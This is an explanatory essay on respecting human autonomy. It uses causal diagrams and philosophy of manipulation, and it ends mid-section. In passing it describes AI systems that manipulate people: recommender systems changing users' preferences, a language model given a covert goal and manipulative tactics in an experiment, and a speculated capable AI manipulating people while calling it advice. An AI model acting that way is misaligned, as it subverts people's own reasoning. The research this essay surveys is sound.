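# Valuing the causal route to outcomes as a basis for respecting human autonomy

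## Outcomes, routes and causal diagrams

Respecting a person's autonomy roughly means leaving them in charge of their own choices. Much of this depends on how their decisions are caused, including who or what influences them. Philosophers have long argued about which causal histories leave a choice the chooser's own. More recently, some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have tried to write a version of the same idea into the goals of AI systems, using causal diagrams, which show what affects what. Both groups start from the idea that an agent can care about how something happens as well as whether it happens.

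Suppose a patient, Mara, has to choose between two treatments, A and B, and her adviser knows the evidence and wants her to recover. Here are three ways she could end up on A. In the first, the adviser says nothing, and Mara reads up on both treatments and picks A because she prefers it. In the second, she is leaning towards B, but changes her mind after he takes her through the trial results honestly, including the parts that favour B. In the third, she is leaning towards B, but he tells her a frightening story about it and she changes her mind out of fear.

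Mara takes A in each version. Suppose she also recovers equally well in each. Someone who knew only that she took A and recovered could not tell which version had happened. Yet the adviser seems to have done something wrong only when he told the frightening story, not when he explained the trial or kept quiet. Can we express an adviser's respect for Mara's choice as a preference about these routes, alongside his wish that she recover?

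### Four words for influence

Autonomy here means governing one's choices by one's own values and reasoning. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems that behave like people, describes the concern as being about the "authorship" of a decision, as distinct from the accuracy of the beliefs behind it. That distinction fits Mara's case well, because even if the frightening story were true in every detail, the question of whose decision it was would remain.

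Persuasion means offering someone facts and reasons that they can weigh and accept or reject. (Some writers use the word for any attempt to change a mind and call this honest kind "rational persuasion".) *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes such persuasion as working only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. Coercion instead changes the person's options. An adviser who threatened to drop Mara as a patient unless she took A would be coercing her, even if she could still think clearly.

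Manipulation is harder to define. A working definition is influence on a person's choice that wrongs them by how it works, though accounts differ on which feature makes it wrong. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats it as a form of power, alongside persuasion, coercion and physical force, and says that distinguishing it from the others is both important and difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. For now, it is enough that the frightening story is fairly clearly manipulation and the honest explanation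 fairly clearly is not.

### Why the outcome seems not to be enough

The philosophers look at routes because manipulation can benefit the person manipulated. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms its target, then manipulating someone for their own benefit could not be even slightly wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people find this implausible. It points to the debate over nudges, which are subtle, deliberate influences meant to get people to choose better. A nudge that leaves people better off may still manipulate them wrongly.

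Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. On that view, Mara's signed consent to A might be fully valid after the honest explanation but have very little validity after the frightening story, even though the form she signs and the treatment she receives are the same in both cases.

There is an obvious reply, which is that the trouble with the frightening story is just more outcomes. Mara has a bad night. She may trust doctors less next year. An adviser who gets used to scaring patients will sooner or later scare one onto the wrong treatment. All of this is fair, and it probably explains a good part of the unease. But one can adjust the example until the costs are gone: the fear passes in a minute, Mara never finds out, the adviser retires the next day. If something still seems wrong, it has to be something about the route. (How much an intuition about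 so scrubbed a case is worth is another matter. People formed their dislike of manipulation in a world where it usually does cost somebody something.)

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule for how judgements of value should line up with causal structure that allows a state's history to affect its value. Very roughly, once one has taken account of a thing's direct effects, nothing else except its own causes should make a further difference to its value. Vassend remarks that a strict consequentialist would probably want to drop the exception for causes, since on that view a state's history should be irrelevant to its value once the state has occurred. The rule doesn't establish that anyone ought to care how Mara came to be on A, but someone who does care is not breaking it.

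*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) begins with AI systems that recommend content. Such a system can earn a high reward, the score it is built to maximise, either by giving people what they like or by changing what they like so that it is easier to predict. Designing a better reward to prevent this would require someone to say which preferences people ought to have, which Farquhar and colleagues call an "unenviable task". They would rather build a system with no systematic incentive to manipulate people's preferences, even towards the "right" ones.

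The philosopher worries that the adviser wrongs Mara, while the engineer worries that nobody can write a trustworthy score for her mental states and that a capable system will exploit any score they do write. The two worries lead to similar proposals, but solving the engineer's problem need not solve the philosopher's. An adviser with nothing to gain from changing Mara's mind might still change it by accident or through carelessness.

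Route and outcome can also diverge when researchers measure them. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish "process harm", which they think manipulation always does because it subverts a person's own deliberation, from "outcome harm", which it does only if it works and the result is bad for the person. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked with a language model that had a covert goal and, in one condition, explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. A control group read information cards that favoured one side. The researchers counted the model's manipulative cues as a stand-in for process harm, and measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently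 predict how well it succeeded, so the outcomes alone would have been a poor guide to how the model produced them.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the outcome measure. It registers any change of mind, so it doesn't distinguish a participant convinced by good evidence from one who gave in to pressure. The same problem arises in Mara's case. The law can also fail to make this distinction. By their account, the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where significant harm results or is likely. An AI adviser that frightened Mara into a treatment that then cured her might well fall outside the ban.

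### Drawing Mara's case

Stating a preference about routes precisely requires a way to describe them, and causal modelling provides the tools. Influence is a causal notion, and the *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, by researchers who study the incentives of AI systems, lists manipulation and deception among the concepts that build on causality. Only a few of the tools are needed here.

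A causal model starts with variables, things that could take one value or another. Five will do for Mara:

- the adviser's action, which covers both what he tells her (nothing, an honest explanation, a frightening story) and what he does for her behind the scenes, such as chasing up a scan
- Mara's beliefs and wishes about the two treatments
- her choice, A or B
- the quality of the care she gets
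- her recovery

An arrow from one variable to another means that the one directly affects the other. Mara's diagram has two chains of arrows, which begin and end in the same place:

adviser's action → Mara's beliefs and wishes → Mara's choice → Mara's recovery

adviser's action → quality of care → Mara's recovery

A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. A mediator is a variable that lies on such a path between an action and an outcome and transmits the action's influence. Mara's beliefs and wishes, and her choice, are mediators between what the adviser does and whether she recovers. On the other path, the mediator is the quality of care.

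The missing arrows matter as much as the ones included. There is no direct arrow from the adviser's action to Mara's choice, so the assumption is that he cannot tick the box for her and can influence her choice only through her mind. There is also no direct arrow from her beliefs to her recovery, which rules out placebo effects. This second assumption may well be false. Adding the arrow would create a third path to account for.

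The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) stresses that whether an influence counts as direct also depends on which variables someone chose to include. In the diagram above, the honest explanation and the frightening story take the same path, from the action to Mara's beliefs and wishes and then to her choice. An adviser who wanted only to avoid having effects along that path would have to give up both. If the middle variable were split into what Mara understands of the trial results and how frightened she is, the two versions would mostly run along different paths, though understanding a risk can also be frightening. A causal diagram can record a distinction between advice and manipulation, but someone has to make that distinction first.

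### Interventions and counterfactuals

Each variable with incoming arrows has a rule, which may be an equation, that determines its value from the variables pointing to it and from background factors outside the diagram, such as Mara's temperament or the biology of her illness. The diagram shows that Mara's choice depends on her beliefs and wishes, but only the rule specifies how.

An intervention, usually written do(X = x), sets a variable to some value from outside and leaves the rest of the model as it was. Suppose a clerical error puts Mara on A regardless of what she decided. In the model, this is do(choice = A), which replaces the rule that made her choice depend on her beliefs and wishes with the fixed value A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable. Her recovery may change because it lies downstream of the choice,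 but her beliefs and wishes, which lie upstream, stay the same.

Setting a variable differs from observing it. A friend learns something about Mara's beliefs if he hears that she chose A, but not if he hears that a clerk put her on A by mistake. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that information can travel along an arrow in both directions, but influence only travels forward. Randomised trials rely on the same idea. In a trial that compares A with B, researchers assign patients to one or the other by something like a coin flip, so the leanings of patients and their advisers don't affect who gets which. Mara can therefore learn from the results what A does, rather than what sort of person tends to pick A.

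A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether Mara would still have chosen A if the adviser had said nothing. To answer it from the model, we hold the background factors at what they actually were (the same Mara, the same illness), intervene to set the adviser's action to silence, and follow the arrows forward. We do not reason backwards, for instance by inferring that if Mara had chosen B, the adviser must have told her something else.

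Mara would have chosen B if the adviser had kept quiet, both in the version where he explained the trial and in the version where he frightened her. So the simplest causal test of interference, whether her choice would have been different without him, gives the same result for honest advice as for manipulation. The proposals AI researchers have made rely heavily on comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so they face the same difficulty.

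### Adding the adviser's point of view

The diagram so far shows which variables affect which, but not what anyone is trying to achieve. An influence diagram adds this by sorting the variables into three types, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls chance, decision and utility variables. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables are what the agent chooses, and utility variables are what it tries to maximize. If the arrows represent causal influence, the diagram is a causal influence diagram.

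In Mara's case, the adviser's action is the decision node, and her recovery is the utility node because it is what he wants. Everything in between is a chance node. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it acts. If the adviser knows that Mara scares easily, an arrow runs from her temperament to his action. He can then follow a policy, which is a rule for what to do given what he knows. One policy is to frighten the people who scare easily, and another is to explain the trial to everyone.

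Mara's choice is labelled a chance node only because the diagram represents the adviser's problem and her choice isn't his to make. The label may still look odd, since she is the one making a decision about her own body. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator takes an interest in reasons as "causal levers" instead of as things that justify a conclusion (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage). An influence diagram shows Mara's mind in just that way, as a link between what the adviser does and what he wants. A considerate adviser and a ruthless one could share the same diagram, so any difference between them has to lie in what each is trying to achieve.

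*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a diagram of almost the same shape for a system that recommends posts. The posts affect how often a user clicks, both directly and through their effect on the user's opinions. The designers are happy for the system to get clicks by showing people things that interest them, but not by making their opinions more extreme and therefore more predictable. The instruction "get more clicks" does not distinguish between these two routes.

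The same goes for an adviser who cares only about recovery. Mara's beliefs and wishes lie on a directed path from his action to recovery, so he may gain by changing them, and he'll use whichever means works best. That could be the honest explanation if she follows evidence closely, but it could easily be the story if she is tired and anxious and the trial results are complicated. One proposal is to have him count only the effects of his action that travel by permitted paths, such as the one through the quality of her care.

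## Deciding what makes a choice a person's own

If the adviser is to count only the effects that travel by permitted paths, someone has to decide which paths to permit. If the aim is for Mara to stay in charge of her choice, that decision depends on what makes a choice hers, and philosophers disagree about that. Anyone formalising respect for choice must therefore first pick a theory of autonomy, and the theories imply quite different conditions on a causal diagram.

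Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, distinguish global autonomy (control over one's life as a whole) from local autonomy (control over a narrower matter, such as a single decision). An adviser mostly threatens local autonomy. Mara may control the rest of her life and still lose control of this one choice because of a frightening story.

### Endorsing one's own wishes

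Harry Frankfurt, in a 1971 paper, and later Gerald Dworkin started from the fact that people have wishes about their wishes. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts, one who hates his craving and one who is happy with it. Both will take the drug, but Frankfurt thought that only the happy addict takes it of his own free will, because only he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. In theories of this kind, which philosophers call hierarchical, a choice is a person's own if, on reflection, she endorses the wish behind it.

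To put this on Mara's diagram, we have to split the variable for her beliefs and wishes. One new variable is the wish that drives her choice, such as the wish to escape what the adviser has made her fear. Another is her attitude to being driven by that wish. The condition is that the two agree. Someone who could examine Mara at the moment of choosing could check this without asking about anything earlier. They would need to know which wish was driving her choice, which is a causal fact, but one that concerns only the last arrow before the choice.

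Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He wrote that a choice's degree of autonomy does "not depend on the origin of the conditions" that led to it (quoted in De Marco and Cyr, 2024, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*). An engineer might welcome this view, because a person's present state is already hard to model without including her past.

The trouble is that wishes about wishes have causes too. Rubel and colleagues describe an employer who values an employee so much in her current job that he keeps promoting other people over her. She comes to think that the management posts are unattractive anyway, with their steep learning curve and longer hours. She may endorse that preference wholeheartedly, yet she formed it because he had closed off the alternative. (Critics also ask why a wish about a wish should have more authority than any other wish. Adding a third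 level only moves the question up.)

The problem is worse with an adviser, because he can influence both what moves Mara and whether she endorses it. If he frightens her and also persuades her that fear is a wise guide in medical matters, she will endorse the fear that moves her. Changing her more thoroughly therefore makes her satisfy the condition better.

### Where the values came from

Alfred Mele illustrates this weakness with a well-known case in his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely long hours and loves it. Beth, an equally talented colleague, cares about many other things and publishes less. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he secretly has psychologists find out what drives Ann, install the same values in Beth and erase her competing values. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, when she reflects on this devotion, approves of it.

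Ann and Beth now look alike to a hierarchical theorist, but most people feel that Ann's way of life is her own and that Beth's, at least for now, is not. In a version from Cyr's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), Beth is a student whose professor has her brainwashed. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. The case is hard because she really does weigh the reasons on each side before deciding to study.

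In a later pair of cases, which De Marco and Cyr quote, Mele contrasts Chuck, who deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about cruelty, with Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. Psychologists implant Chuck's values in Sally overnight but leave her memory intact. She is startled by a desire to kill a neighbour, but she checks it against her new values, finds that it fits them, and acts on it. Many people blame Chuck for his killings but don't blame Sally for hers.

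A causal diagram can show Ann and Beth with the same present mental states and the same rules leading from those states to what they do. They differ only in the arrows that lead into their values. Ann's arrows come from years of experience and reflection. The dean very nearly intervenes on Beth's values in the technical sense, because her own experience no longer shapes them. Testing Beth's present motives won't reveal this, so anyone who thinks it matters needs a diagram that includes how her values arose, and a view about which kinds of arrow are acceptable.

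John Christman's theory, as Rubel and colleagues present it, takes history into account less directly. He requires competence, meaning that a person can form intentions based on her values and reflect on them critically. He also requires that she would not feel alienated from those values if she reflected on them in light of how she came to have them, over time and in a range of conditions. She is alienated from a value if she finds that it can't be part of an acceptable story of who she is. The condition on the diagram is therefore counterfactual. It depends on whether Mara would disown her fear of treatment B if an intervention made her reflect at length on how she came to have it. If she would say "he only told me that to scare me" and drop the fear, it was not her own.

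This seems about right for Mara, but a more thorough adviser could cause problems for the theory. If the dean gave Beth a cheerful attitude to brainwashing along with her love of work, she might reflect on that love for years without feeling alienated from it. Christman can reply that the reflection must be undistorted, and that the dean's tampering distorts it. That may well be true, but then much of what the theory was meant to explain depends on what counts as distortion.

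Any historical theory also needs an account of which histories stop a value from being a person's own, since everyone's values have causes. Joel Feinberg, whom Rubel and colleagues quote, observed that nobody selects "his country, his language, his social community and traditions". Values can also change suddenly and uninvited in ordinary life. De Marco and Cyr mention new parents and religious converts, some of whom report radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled. Yet few people would deny that a new father's devotion to his child is his own.

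### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) considers how a person's decisions would change if her reasons were different. Roughly, a person acts from a reasons-responsive mechanism if she can recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern and would, in at least some circumstances, act differently if she had good reason to. The book is about moral responsibility, but the idea applies fairly easily to autonomy.

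This condition applies to the rule that determines Mara's choice, not to the actual value of any variable. If we add a variable for the trial results and intervene on it so that they favour B, Mara would switch to B after an honest explanation, but after the frightening story she would stay on A whatever the trial had shown. The test therefore separates the two cases as we would hope, without using information about her past.

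This needs some care, though. Suppose the adviser frightens patients away from a treatment only when it is worse for them. If the trial had favoured B, he would have told Mara a frightening story about A, and she would have chosen B. Her choice follows the evidence, but only because his judgement does. To find out whether she is responding to reasons herself, we have to keep his story the same while changing the trial results, so that the evidence can affect her choice only through her own understanding.

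The best-known difficulty is again Beth's case, because she responds to reasons very well given her new values. If someone offered her a good philosophical reason to take the camping trip after all, she would go. Fischer and Ravizza therefore added that the mechanism has to be the agent's own, and that agents make it their own by coming to see themselves as responsible for what it produces. This process happens over time, so their full theory is partly historical too. Critics reply that a manipulator could induce this attitude along with everything else.

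Marina Oshana objects more generally that theories like these make autonomy depend too much on a person's psychology. She thinks it also depends on a person's social circumstances, including her relationships and the options open to her. For Mara, this would mean adding variables such as whether she can get a second opinion or change advisers. Rubel and colleagues combine the psychological and social approaches, which seems sensible for practical purposes because it is much easier to find out whether a patient can get a second opinion than whether she would feel alienated from her fear.

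### Professor Plum

Each of these theorists hopes to mark off the causes that leave a choice the chooser's own. Derk Pereboom has an argument that no such line will hold. His target is compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. The argument runs through four cases, in each of which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons:

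1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states at any time. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Without the button he would not have done it.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he will later reason in this way.
3. There are no neuroscientists. Plum's community brings him up to be egoistic.
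4. Nobody plans anything. Plum grows up in an ordinary deterministic world and comes to reason in the same way.

In all four cases Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions, since he responds to reasons and his decision conforms to his higher-order wishes. Yet in the first case he doesn't seem responsible. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next could change that. He thinks it hardly matters whether the scientists act just before the decision or decades earlier, whether they shape Plum with technology or his community does so through upbringing, or whether anyone intends the result. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that if determinism is true, no one is.

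The philosopher Kristin Mickelson breaks the reasoning into three steps. The first case is a counterexample to a particular set of compatibilist conditions. The second step is the generalisation that no set of such conditions is sufficient. The third is an explanation of why none is, which for Pereboom is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does. Someone could accept the counterexample but reject the other two steps. They would then have learned only that a particular set of conditions, such as Frankfurt's, is incomplete, which the example of Ann and Beth already suggested.

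Compatibilists have two main ways to resist. Those who take what Michael McKenna called the soft line look for a relevant difference between two of the cases. The standard worry is that the other side can always build a new case without that difference. For instance, a soft-liner might say that manipulators bypass a person's existing capacities, but in Mele's example a goddess called Diana does all her work on a zygote, before there are any capacities to bypass. Those who take the hard line accept that Plum is responsible even in the first case. McKenna prefers to argue in the opposite direction, from case four to case one. He says an open-minded person should be undecided about whether the ordinary Plum of case four is responsible, and if the cases are alike, she should be undecided about the first one too.

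All of this is about responsibility, which is less closely connected to autonomy than it may seem. Fischer has suggested that when people react to manipulated agents, they are noticing a loss of autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. That helps a compatibilist about responsibility, but it is less helpful to someone trying to define autonomy, since Pereboom's argument from one case to the next might apply equally well to autonomy.

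Still, an adviser probably doesn't need to resolve the four-case argument. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values while she sleeps. Natalie may have lost her autonomy, but nobody has disrespected it. Respect is something one person shows another, so an adviser doesn't need to know whether Mara is the ultimate source of her choice. He has to decide what to say to her, and explaining the trial may differ importantly from frightening her, even if both her choice and his have causes that go back to the Big Bang. But this doesn't tell him which of her existing wishes to protect. If a previous doctor frightened her off treatment B, he could be respecting her or abandoning her by leaving that fear alone.

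### Which cause the choice depends on most

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias took the soft line in 2017, using the kind of causal model that AI researchers use. They rely on interventionism, which builds on the common-sense idea that changing a cause in the right way should change its effect (*Causation and Manipulability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Tierney and Glick (2020), in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, set out the reply and then criticise it. It concerns two men whose lives follow exactly the same course. Danny finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's ID, thinks about returning it, and keeps the money. Manny does the same, but thirty years earlier the goddess Diana assembled the zygote he grew from precisely so that he would. In both cases an intervention on the man's decision would change what happens to the money, so both decisions are causes of the theft. Deery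 and Nahmias ask which cause the theft depends on most invariantly. If X and W are both causes of Y, then X has the stronger relation to Y when:

1. with background conditions fixed, it predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than W's relation does under interventions on W; and
2. it predicts Y across a wider range of changes in the background conditions.

The causal source of an action is the cause with the strongest relation to it. On this account, a person acts freely only if that source is his own decision-making.

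Danny's decision would have led him to keep the money in rain or snow, and whether the wallet was black or brown, though not if a police officer had turned up. No event before his birth is connected to the theft nearly as dependably, because small changes along the way would have led to a different outcome, so Danny is the source of the theft. Manny's decision is exactly as dependable as Danny's, but Diana's is more so, since she would have planned around the police officer, and that makes her the source of Manny's theft. Deery and Nahmias treat Plum in the same way. The neuroscientists in the first two cases can ensure that he kills White. It is less clear how a community could, and in an ordinary deterministic world nothing outside Plum ensures it. If Deery and Nahmias are right, there is a relevant difference somewhere in Pereboom's sequence of cases.

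The idea applies naturally to Mara. If her adviser is set on A and will try tears or flattery if the frightening story fails, we can predict from his intention that she will take A, whether she is tired or rested and whichever treatment the trial favours. If he instead explains the trial honestly and leaves it there, the outcome depends much more on her. She would have taken B if she had minded the side effects of A more.

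Tierney and Glick object that the two conditions, which they call reliability and stability, can point to different sources. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is more reliable because it can vary in many ways, such as the method or the day, and each variation predicts a different murder. The boss's decision is more stable because he can hire another assassin if this one falls ill or loses her nerve.

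Deery and Nahmias could require a source to meet both conditions, but then neither the boss nor the assassin is the source of the murder, and neither is responsible. They could let either condition suffice, but then Manny counts as a source of his own theft, since his decision is as reliable as Diana's, and the contrast with Danny disappears. They could put stability first, but Tierney and Glick object with the example of a car crash caused by both a distracted driver and a pothole. The pothole might well predict the crash across a wider range of conditions, but it would be strange to excuse the driver for that reason. Allowing degrees of sourcehood doesn't help either, because then Manny and Danny are sources to exactly the same degree.

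Using the account to detect manipulation raises another problem. Deery and Nahmias accept that if Diana could not ensure the theft, Manny might be its source, just as Danny is. By the same reasoning, an adviser who manipulates Mara by telling her one frightening story and then leaving the room may not be the source of her choice, because a phone call from a sensible friend would have undone the story's effect. Invariance seems to measure how firmly someone controls an outcome, and many manipulators have only weak control.

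### Manipulation without an uncaused will

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would resemble the human brain, wanted a definition of manipulation robust enough to build into such a system's motives. His current guess, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), is that no useful one exists. The "ontology" in the title is a picture of what the world contains, and he thinks the messed-up part is free will.

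Byrnes begins with the psychological claim that people tend to treat their own feelings as properties of things, so that a surprising thing seems to have unpredictability built into it. If its behaviour is unpredictable in detail but reliably leads to the same outcome, we say that it wants that outcome. Someone reaching for a coffee, for example, may move her arm in many ways, but she ends up drinking the coffee. We apply the same picture to ourselves and imagine a self whose wants have no prior cause. If someone then points out a cause, the choice feels less free. Byrnes gives the example of ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases, which can make him feel slightly "puppeteered" when he goes looking for food.

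On his account, we judge that someone has been manipulated by tracing an action back until we reach one of these supposedly uncaused wills. Suppose Bob deceives you about what a button does and you press it. Intuitively, the button went down because of what Bob wanted. But Bob's will has causes too, and so does yours. The better an observer can predict people, the more clearly it will see their deepest wishes as products of biology and circumstance, and the less sense it will make to ask whose will an action came from. Byrnes compares influencing people, seen this way, to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody worries about letting the rocks express themselves. He expects a sufficiently capable AI system to see people similarly, so that a desire not to manipulate them would stop constraining it.

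He also finds little reassurance in how humans behave, because people who become good at changing what others want tend to keep doing it and call it "inspiration" or "charismatic leadership". An AI system with its own goal might do the same and describe it to itself as helpful advice, even if it sincerely wished not to manipulate anyone.

Several commenters on the essay replied that the ordinary concepts still make sense without an uncaused will. One defined deception using only preferences and beliefs. On this definition, an agent deceives another when he tells her falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on those beliefs in a way that serves his preferences. Another pointed out that control theory, the mathematics of thermostats and autopilots, already defines controlling for something as pushing an error signal towards zero. A third suggested that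 an action is free when the most important part of its explanation ends in the person's own psychology, rather than in her surroundings or someone else's scheming. Deery and Nahmias tried to make a similar idea precise.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, counts an agent as having free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and has mental states that make the difference to what it does. The agent doesn't need to be unpredictable or have an uncaused will. List notes that a judge who asks whether a defendant acted freely doesn't ask whether the defendant controlled everything that formed his character.

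These replies seem right as far as they go. Whether Mara's choice would have changed with the evidence is a fact about how her mind works, and it remains a fact however well someone can predict her. There is also some evidence against Byrnes's diagnosis in the literature on Plum. De Marco and Cyr describe a manipulated killer, Paru, whose decision is not determined. Until the last moment she might kill either of two neighbours or simply fall unconscious. If manipulation seemed bad only because it replaced an uncaused will, leaving the decision open should help, but Paru still doesn't seem responsible to many people. (Byrnes could answer that we trace her act to the manipulators' wills anyway.)

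The replies do less to separate manipulation from advice. Mara, frightened onto treatment A, has free will by List's criteria: she has goals, she could have chosen B, and her fear made the difference. The commenter's definition of deception works for Bob, but it would miss a frightening story that was true and complete. It also has little to say about Beth, whose values changed while her beliefs about the world stayed accurate. Byrnes himself granted in the discussion that well-defined notions of optimisation overlap with the everyday idea of wanting. His remaining complaint is that he has not found one that separates good changes of desire from bad ones. (He rejects an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting, because he thinks it could not explain difficult things to them.)

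Another commenter proposed sorting changes of opinion into legitimate and illegitimate ones. Roughly, a change is legitimate if the person regards the opinion she would end up with as more trustworthy than her present one. People who refuse heroin although they know they would come to want more of it are treating that change as illegitimate. The proposal doesn't rely on an uncaused will, and it adds a way to sort routes by the person's own standards before the change takes place, which historical theories lacked. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" was probably a better word than "not manipulating" but thought it referred to a complicated bundle of human wishes. The commenter had already said he expected a full account to be as complex as human values.

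The problem Byrnes raises doesn't require a perfect predictor. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that even determinism would not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours, which may rule out a goddess like Diana. But if the adviser can predict even roughly what Mara will choose after each thing he might say, including nothing, then he is picking among her choices whatever he does. Even if he doesn't aim at one of them, he can't help knowing where his words are likely to lead.

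### How people judge manipulated agents

Byrnes and Pereboom both appeal to people's intuitions, some of which psychologists have tested. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments on which features of manipulation make people hold the manipulated person less responsible. They wrote six stories, each a chain of five events that ends in a death. In one, a tourist on top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee on the street. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks a table into a man named Cedric, who dies. In a matching version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, which splashes the businessman. He would rather kill someone than be scalded, and he knocks the table over with the same intention.

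The first experiment compared full manipulation with an influence that involved no agent. It also varied whether the second link in the chain was a person or something like a dog, which gave four versions of each story and 24 in total. Each of the 480 participants, recruited online in the United States, read one version, or about twenty people per version. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each party caused the death, acted of its own free will, was morally responsible and deserved blame. Participants held the businessman less responsible when the tourist had manipulated him than when the pigeon had triggered his action.

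Murray and Lombrozo used the other six experiments to add the features of manipulation one at a time. They varied whether the first cause was a person and whether that person acted intentionally, foresaw the effects, intended the second person's action, and intended that action to cause the death. In the last experiment, the first person intended all of this in both versions, but in one he altered the second person's surroundings and in the other he bypassed that person's mental states, for example with a drug. Several of these features affected the ratings, but bypassing lowered the second person's rated responsibility the most.

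Phillips and Shaw found in 2015 that the manipulator's intention matters too. Their participants read about a group of workers who attack a village. They blamed the workers less when the government had intentionally manipulated them into the attack than when its influence was unintentional, or when events took an unplanned route to the same result. In a 2013 study summarised by Murray and Lombrozo, Adam Feltz gave participants Pereboom's four cases and found that their judgements of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly across all four. He also found that a brain tumour reduced judgements of responsibility much less than an intentional manipulator did.

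Feltz's result is a problem for Pereboom, whose argument depends on people seeing no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, though he can reply that they are being inconsistent. The evidence fits Byrnes's view that people care whether an action traces back to somebody else's intention. It fits less well with his claim that any deterministic explanation feels like a complete loss of freedom, because Murray and Lombrozo cite several studies in which most participants said that people in a deterministic world can be free and responsible. An earlier paper by Murray and Nahmias suggests that determinism worries people mainly when they confuse it with bypassing, which the paper defines as actions not depending causally on the person's own beliefs, desires and deliberations.

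One can look for bypassing on a causal diagram, but the strict definition is too narrow to cover the drugged businessman, whose action does depend on a desire. The drug bypasses the reasoning that would normally form or check such a desire. The diagram therefore needs a separate variable for that reasoning, to show whether the influence passes through it. The influence of a drug in someone's coffee clearly does not. A frightening story is harder to classify, because it gives Mara something to think about as well as something to fear.

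## Telling manipulation from honest advice

An adviser who wants to leave Mara's choice to her has to know which kinds of influence to avoid. He can't avoid them all, since even a dry account of the trial might change her mind. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes suspects that people partly sort influences by whether they like them, calling a conversation "counsel" if it seems good and manipulation if it seems bad. If that were the whole distinction, a causal diagram could not capture it. Leaving the distinction vague also causes practical problems. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, anyone who wants to monitor an AI system for manipulative outputs first has to say what manipulation is.

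The main philosophical definitions of manipulation refer to different parts of Mara's diagram: the path an influence takes, the state of mind it leaves her in, whether she knows about it, and how the adviser chose it.

### Going around a person's reasoning

If subliminal advertising worked as well as people fear, a hidden "Drink Coke" message would make someone buy a Coke without giving her anything to deliberate about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to introduce the idea that manipulation can be defined as influence that bypasses reason, as the drug in the businessman's coffee did.

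Guilt trips are a counterexample. Suppose the adviser tells Mara how hurt he will be if she turns down A after all the work he has done. She thinks it over, perhaps for days, and gives in. He influenced her through her deliberation, yet most people would call this manipulation. A defender can reply that an influence bypasses reason whenever it brings something non-rational into the deliberation, which is close to Raz's idea of perverting the way a person decides. But a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may also do that, and so does wearing a suit to an interview, since an employer learns very little about a candidate from what they wear on one day.

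Massimo Renzo gave a more careful reply in 2025. He thinks a manipulator uses the target's ability to respond to reasons but interferes with it, so that she does something she lacks good reason to do, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This covers the guilt trip, and also the frightening story when A is the better treatment, provided that Mara takes A out of fear and not because of the evidence. According to the encyclopedia, Renzo's account is hard to assess until someone says which kinds of reasons count, since there are many (moral, prudential, those a person has and those she merely thinks she has). In causal terms, this means saying which variables Mara's choice ought to depend on.

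### Leaving the mind in a faulty state

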